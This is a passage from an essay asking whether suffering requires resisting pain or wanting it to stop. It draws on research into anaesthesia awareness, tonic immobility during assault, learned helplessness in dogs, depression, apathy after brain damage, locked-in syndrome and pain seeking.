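Pandit's theory is better at explaining why the brain wakes up than why waking up feels bad. He accepts that critics could call it a theory made to fit the facts, since it has not yet led to a testable prediction. He also accepts that some of the differences he relies on may be due to how well people were prepared, which is a serious alternative explanation. Pandit and colleagues had earlier cited experiments on informed volunteers as evidence that paralysis need not be distressing if people expect and understand it, though being unable to breathe usually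 is. Pandit now cites one of those experiments as evidence that trying to move while paralysed is distressing. Both claims could be true if people who know what is happening don't keep trying to move.

There is little other evidence to settle this. Schuller, Voss and Barry (2024) note in *Awake Total Neuromuscular Blockade as Experienced by Anesthesiologist Volunteers* that researchers have hardly studied what it is like to be awake under neuromuscular blocking drugs, though doctors have used them for more than 70 years.

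### Immobility during an assault

Terror alone can stop a person from moving. *Tonic immobility* is an involuntary state in which an animal or a person facing an inescapable threat becomes still, feels less pain and hardly responds to anything. *Exposure to trauma-relevant pictures is associated with tachycardia in victims* places this state last in a sequence of defences, after freezing, flight and fight. Tonic immobility may help prey survive, because a predator is less likely to attack again once the animal stops struggling and calling.

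Gbahabo, Duma and colleagues (2024), in *I did not scream. i could not; i was terrified*, interviewed 13 women in Lagos about becoming immobile while being raped. The title quotes one of the women. She says that she could not scream, which is different from not wanting to, and nobody should take her stillness for acceptance. She also says that she blocked her mind, which sounds like a way of getting away without moving.

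A person in tonic immobility doesn't move away. If an urge is a readiness of the muscles to act, it is hard to say whether she has an urge to move, because her muscles are often rigid rather than limp. She plainly still wants the assault to stop. The immobility itself could also count as resistance, because its biological function is to reduce harm, but then a person could resist through a response that she didn't choose and that keeps her from doing what she wants.

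Immobility may reduce bodily pain without relieving fear. Fulkerson and Cohen note that cornered prey animals release natural opioids as they freeze, and infer that the animals presumably suffer less when suffering is no longer useful. But the woman in Lagos was terrified. In a small study reported in *Doing neuroscience in Brazil*, 10 of 23 patients with post-traumatic stress disorder after urban violence said that they had been immobile during the attack, and these patients improved less with medication than the others. All 23 already had the disorder, so the study can't show how often immobility leads to lasting harm, but it doesn't suggest that immobility spared these 10 patients.

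### Dogs that stayed where they were

A paralysed patient can't move away, but an animal may stay put even when it is free to leave. In *From helplessness to controllability*, Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023) use "learned helplessness" for the passivity, fear and other harmful effects that follow bad events an animal can't control but don't follow events it can control.

In the 1960s, Russell Leaf and Bruce Overmier, two graduate students at the University of Pennsylvania, exposed dogs to 64 trials in which a tone accompanied a shock to the feet. According to *From helplessness to controllability*, they discovered by accident that most of these dogs later failed to learn to escape shocks in a different box, where they only had to jump a small hurdle. Dogs that hadn't been through the earlier trials learned to escape very easily.

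In *Learned Helplessness*, Maier and Seligman (1976) reviewed the evidence for their original theory that the dogs stopped trying because they had learned that nothing they did made any difference. If that is right, a dog that stopped trying could want the shock to end as much as ever. Similarly, a tenant may stop calling a landlord who never answers, but she is still cold and wants the heating fixed.

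In *Learned Helplessness at Fifty*, Maier and Seligman (2016) concluded that they had got the theory backwards. They now think that passivity is the unlearned reaction to prolonged shock or other bad events, and that an animal can overcome it by learning that it has control. *Is Learned Helplessness Learned* supports using neuroscience to test a psychological theory, but argues that the evidence for the revision is still insufficient.

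The revision changes what we can infer from a dog lying on the floor. On the old theory, the dog has concluded that trying to escape is futile, and we can reasonably think it still wants to escape. On the new theory, prolonged shock shuts down escape directly, and the dog need not have concluded anything. It may have lost the urge to jump too, so we can't tell from its behaviour whether it still wants to escape.

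According to *The Role of Uncontrollable Trauma in the Development of PTSD*, rats that have received uncontrollable shocks become passive and seem numb to new ones, but also become especially fearful of places like the one where they were shocked. This fear shows that the shocks were aversive at some point, since a rat that didn't mind them would have no reason to fear such places. It doesn't show whether the rat is averse to a new shock while it lies there or, since the rat seems numb, how bad that shock feels.

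### Depression and the loss of drive

Psychologists used helplessness largely as a model of depression. *The Use of Behavioral Reconsolidation Interference in Depressive Disorders* reports that helplessness experiments have reproduced every criterion that an earlier edition of the American psychiatric manual listed for major depression, except suicidal thoughts. The exception matters to this dispute because suicidal thoughts can be the clearest sign that a person who barely moves or speaks still wants to escape their state.

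In severe depression, people may talk and move slowly and need an hour to get out of bed. *The blind men and the elephant* notes that a person can lose so much motivation that they are unable to meet their own basic needs. Such a person makes no move away from anything and may feel no urge to. They may still want relief, because people can want something and be unable to start on it. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* describes patients with adynamia, a lack of drive after brain damage, who talk about their plans and often know what they want to do but can't get going. If some depressed people are like this, their inactivity is no evidence that they have stopped wanting their misery to end.

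A rarer condition looks similar from outside but seems to feel very different. The French neurologist Dominique Laplane described patients who had lost almost all initiative, and called their condition "loss of psychic self-activation". It is also known as auto-activation deficit or, in Michel Habib's term, athymhormia. According to *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, these patients hardly move or speak unless someone prompts them, lose interest in what used to matter to them, and report "mental emptiness". The usual cause is damage on both sides of the brain to the basal ganglia, clusters of cells deep in the brain that help start and select actions. *The Possible Role of Apathy on Conflict Monitoring* adds that these patients may stay quietly in one place all day, and that their emotional reactions are weak and brief.

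A severely depressed man and a man with this condition might both sit in an armchair all afternoon, the first in torment and the second apparently not minding. Inactivity is therefore very weak evidence of whether someone is suffering. The second man is also a problem for Corns's theory, because he has lost far more of his agency than most people who are suffering.

Perhaps he doesn't suffer because he has lost his aversions along with his drive, as a desire theorist might say. The damage could equally have dulled his feelings directly, leaving him with little to be averse to. He has also lost most of his capacity for pleasure, which suggests that the damage affects feeling quite generally. *Cognitive, Emotional, and Auto-Activation Dimensions of Apathy in Parkinson's Disease* presents a third possibility, from Richard Levy and Bruno Dubois. They think the damage weakens the link between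 a reward and the behaviour that would obtain it, without affecting how patients process a situation emotionally. If so, a patient could find something unpleasant and do nothing about it, and he might seem flat to doctors partly because he expresses little of what he feels.

Prompting briefly restores these patients' activity, so doctors could ask them the same two questions during a mild pain as for the meditators: how bad it feels and whether they want it to stop.

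### Happiness in locked-in syndrome

People with locked-in syndrome have lost the ability to act but not their drive. The syndrome usually results from a stroke in the brainstem. They are fully conscious but can't speak or move their limbs, and at first many can communicate only by blinking or moving their eyes up and down. Most people would expect them to be miserable.

For *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome* (2011), Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 168 members of a French patients' association. Ninety-one replied, and 65 of them answered enough questions for the analysis. Those 65 rated their well-being on a scale from −5, the worst period of their lives, to +5, the best period before their illness. Forty-seven gave a rating of 0 or more, with a median of +3. The other 18 gave negative ratings, with a median of −4.

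These figures probably overstate well-being. The analysis covers only 39 percent of the people Bruno and colleagues contacted, and those who skipped the well-being questions had more pain than those who answered them. Most respondents needed a carer's help to reply. Seventy percent had regained some limb movement and 55 percent some speech, so many were no longer completely locked in. About half of those classed as happy did not want doctors to resuscitate them if their heart stopped, which is hard to reconcile with their ratings. But only 4 of the 59 people who answered the question about euthanasia wanted it.

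A later survey had similar results. *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* (Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues, 2015) compared the answers that 39 patients gave in 2007 and 2013. According to *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, nearly 75 percent reported a stable or better quality of life, and patients' level of disability in 2007 was unrelated to their quality of life in 2013. The comparison could include only patients who survived until 2013.

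Even with a generous allowance for bias, some people who can do almost nothing for themselves are not miserable, so losing the power to act is not enough for suffering. Bruno and colleagues suggest that the happy patients had adjusted their needs and values to their condition, while the unhappy ones couldn't let go of the needs of their earlier lives. This explanation suits attitude theories, because two people with the same paralysis would then differ mainly in what they still want. It also fits the finding that the unhappy patients were more often dissatisfied with how they could get about and spend their free time. But the unhappy patients were also more anxious and had been locked in for less time, and all the factors measured explained only 38 percent of the differences in well-being.

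How people rate their lives is also a poor guide to how they feel at a given moment. In another French survey, *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 25 of 51 patients said they were in pain, and most of those 25 had not told the clinical staff. A nurse who saw a patient neither flinch nor complain could easily have missed pain that kept the patient awake at night.

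### Deciding to keep still

In Fulkerson and Cohen's vaccination case, the patient can move but chooses not to. They compare this with an ordinary decision. Suppose you have a paper to finish but decide to spend the afternoon at the beach. You may feel a twinge about the paper as you walk there, but you don't have to struggle to keep walking. With the needle in your arm, you still have to "fight through" the pain for the whole two minutes after deciding to stay still.

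Fulkerson and Cohen deny that this is weakness of will. A dieter who eats a sundae against her better judgement gives in, whereas the patient may be trying hard not to flinch, and succeeding. They also deny that it is a reflex, because people in pain can do complicated and deliberate things to get away from it. On their view, pain puts pressure on the decision to keep the arm still rather than forcing the arm to move.

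Knowing that a pain is harmless does little to reduce the urge to move away from it. In the thermal grill illusion, bars at 20°C alternate with bars at 40°C. People can touch either kind separately without discomfort, and they know that neither can injure them. But when they lay a hand across the whole grill, it seems to burn so intensely that they can't keep their hand there.

The patient isn't moving away, and her considered choice is to stay. She still has an urge to move, and her effort to hold still provides the independent evidence of that urge that a defender of the resistance view needs. But this is evidence that an urge usually survives a decision, not that suffering requires an urge. Fulkerson and Cohen themselves say that the conflict between urge and choice is a consequence of suffering, and neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

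Fulkerson and Cohen also think that the conflict between pain and reason can produce further suffering. People with nerve damage may know that their pain doesn't indicate any danger, and still have to take it into account whenever they choose a chair or a shirt. Fulkerson and Cohen suggest that this endless conflict contributes to the depression and helplessness that often come with chronic pain. They cite a study in which depressive symptoms and the belief that the pain was permanent were the best predictors of later disability. That finding is compatible with their suggestion, but the study didn't measure conflict between pain and reason.

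### People who go looking for pain

Pain seekers go further than the patient, because they move towards what hurts. Capsaicin, the hot ingredient in chillies, activates receptors that normally respond only to dangerous heat, yet many people keep choosing to eat spicy food.

Some people who eat spicy food probably enjoy the meal as a whole and put up with the burning. They reach for the yoghurt between mouthfuls, so they still have an urge to relieve it. Others like the burning itself, which raises the same difficulty as Kylie's enjoyment of her aching muscles. A desire theorist will say that the burning isn't unpleasant for them, and a felt-quality theorist can say that it is unpleasant and they like it anyway. Most people wouldn't call either case suffering.

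Sexual masochists seek out stronger pain, but usually a particular kind, from someone they trust. They react as anyone else does to accidental pain, such as shutting a finger in a car door. Many agree on a word that will stop the activity at once, which suggests that they expect they could come to want the pain to end. Some people who injure themselves say that it relieves emotional distress. They move towards one pain to escape something they find worse, so they are not examples of suffering without resistance either.

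### Which part of the person resists

During a vaccination, as in the self-inflicted pinch, the patient's decision to stay still opposes her urge to pull away. In Powers's terms, a higher control loop opposes a lower one. When a patient wakes during surgery, her decision and her urge agree. She wants to move, decides to move and tries to, and only her muscles fail to respond. During the assault in Lagos, an automatic defence seems to have kept the woman still while she wanted to scream.

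So resistance can come from the part of a person that decides or from a part that the person is trying to overrule. A theory that covered only one of these would miss some clear cases of suffering. The urge theory can cover them all if an urge need not reach the muscles, and the desire theory can do so if a desire need not outweigh the person's other desires.

Suffering therefore requires neither movement away nor the ability to move. It could still require an inner urge or desire, because the people who could describe their ordeal usually said they had wanted it to stop. The helpless dogs and the most severely depressed people are the most likely exceptions. But a dog can't say whether the shock still feels bad or whether it still wants the shock to end, and doctors have the same difficulty with patients too depressed to speak.
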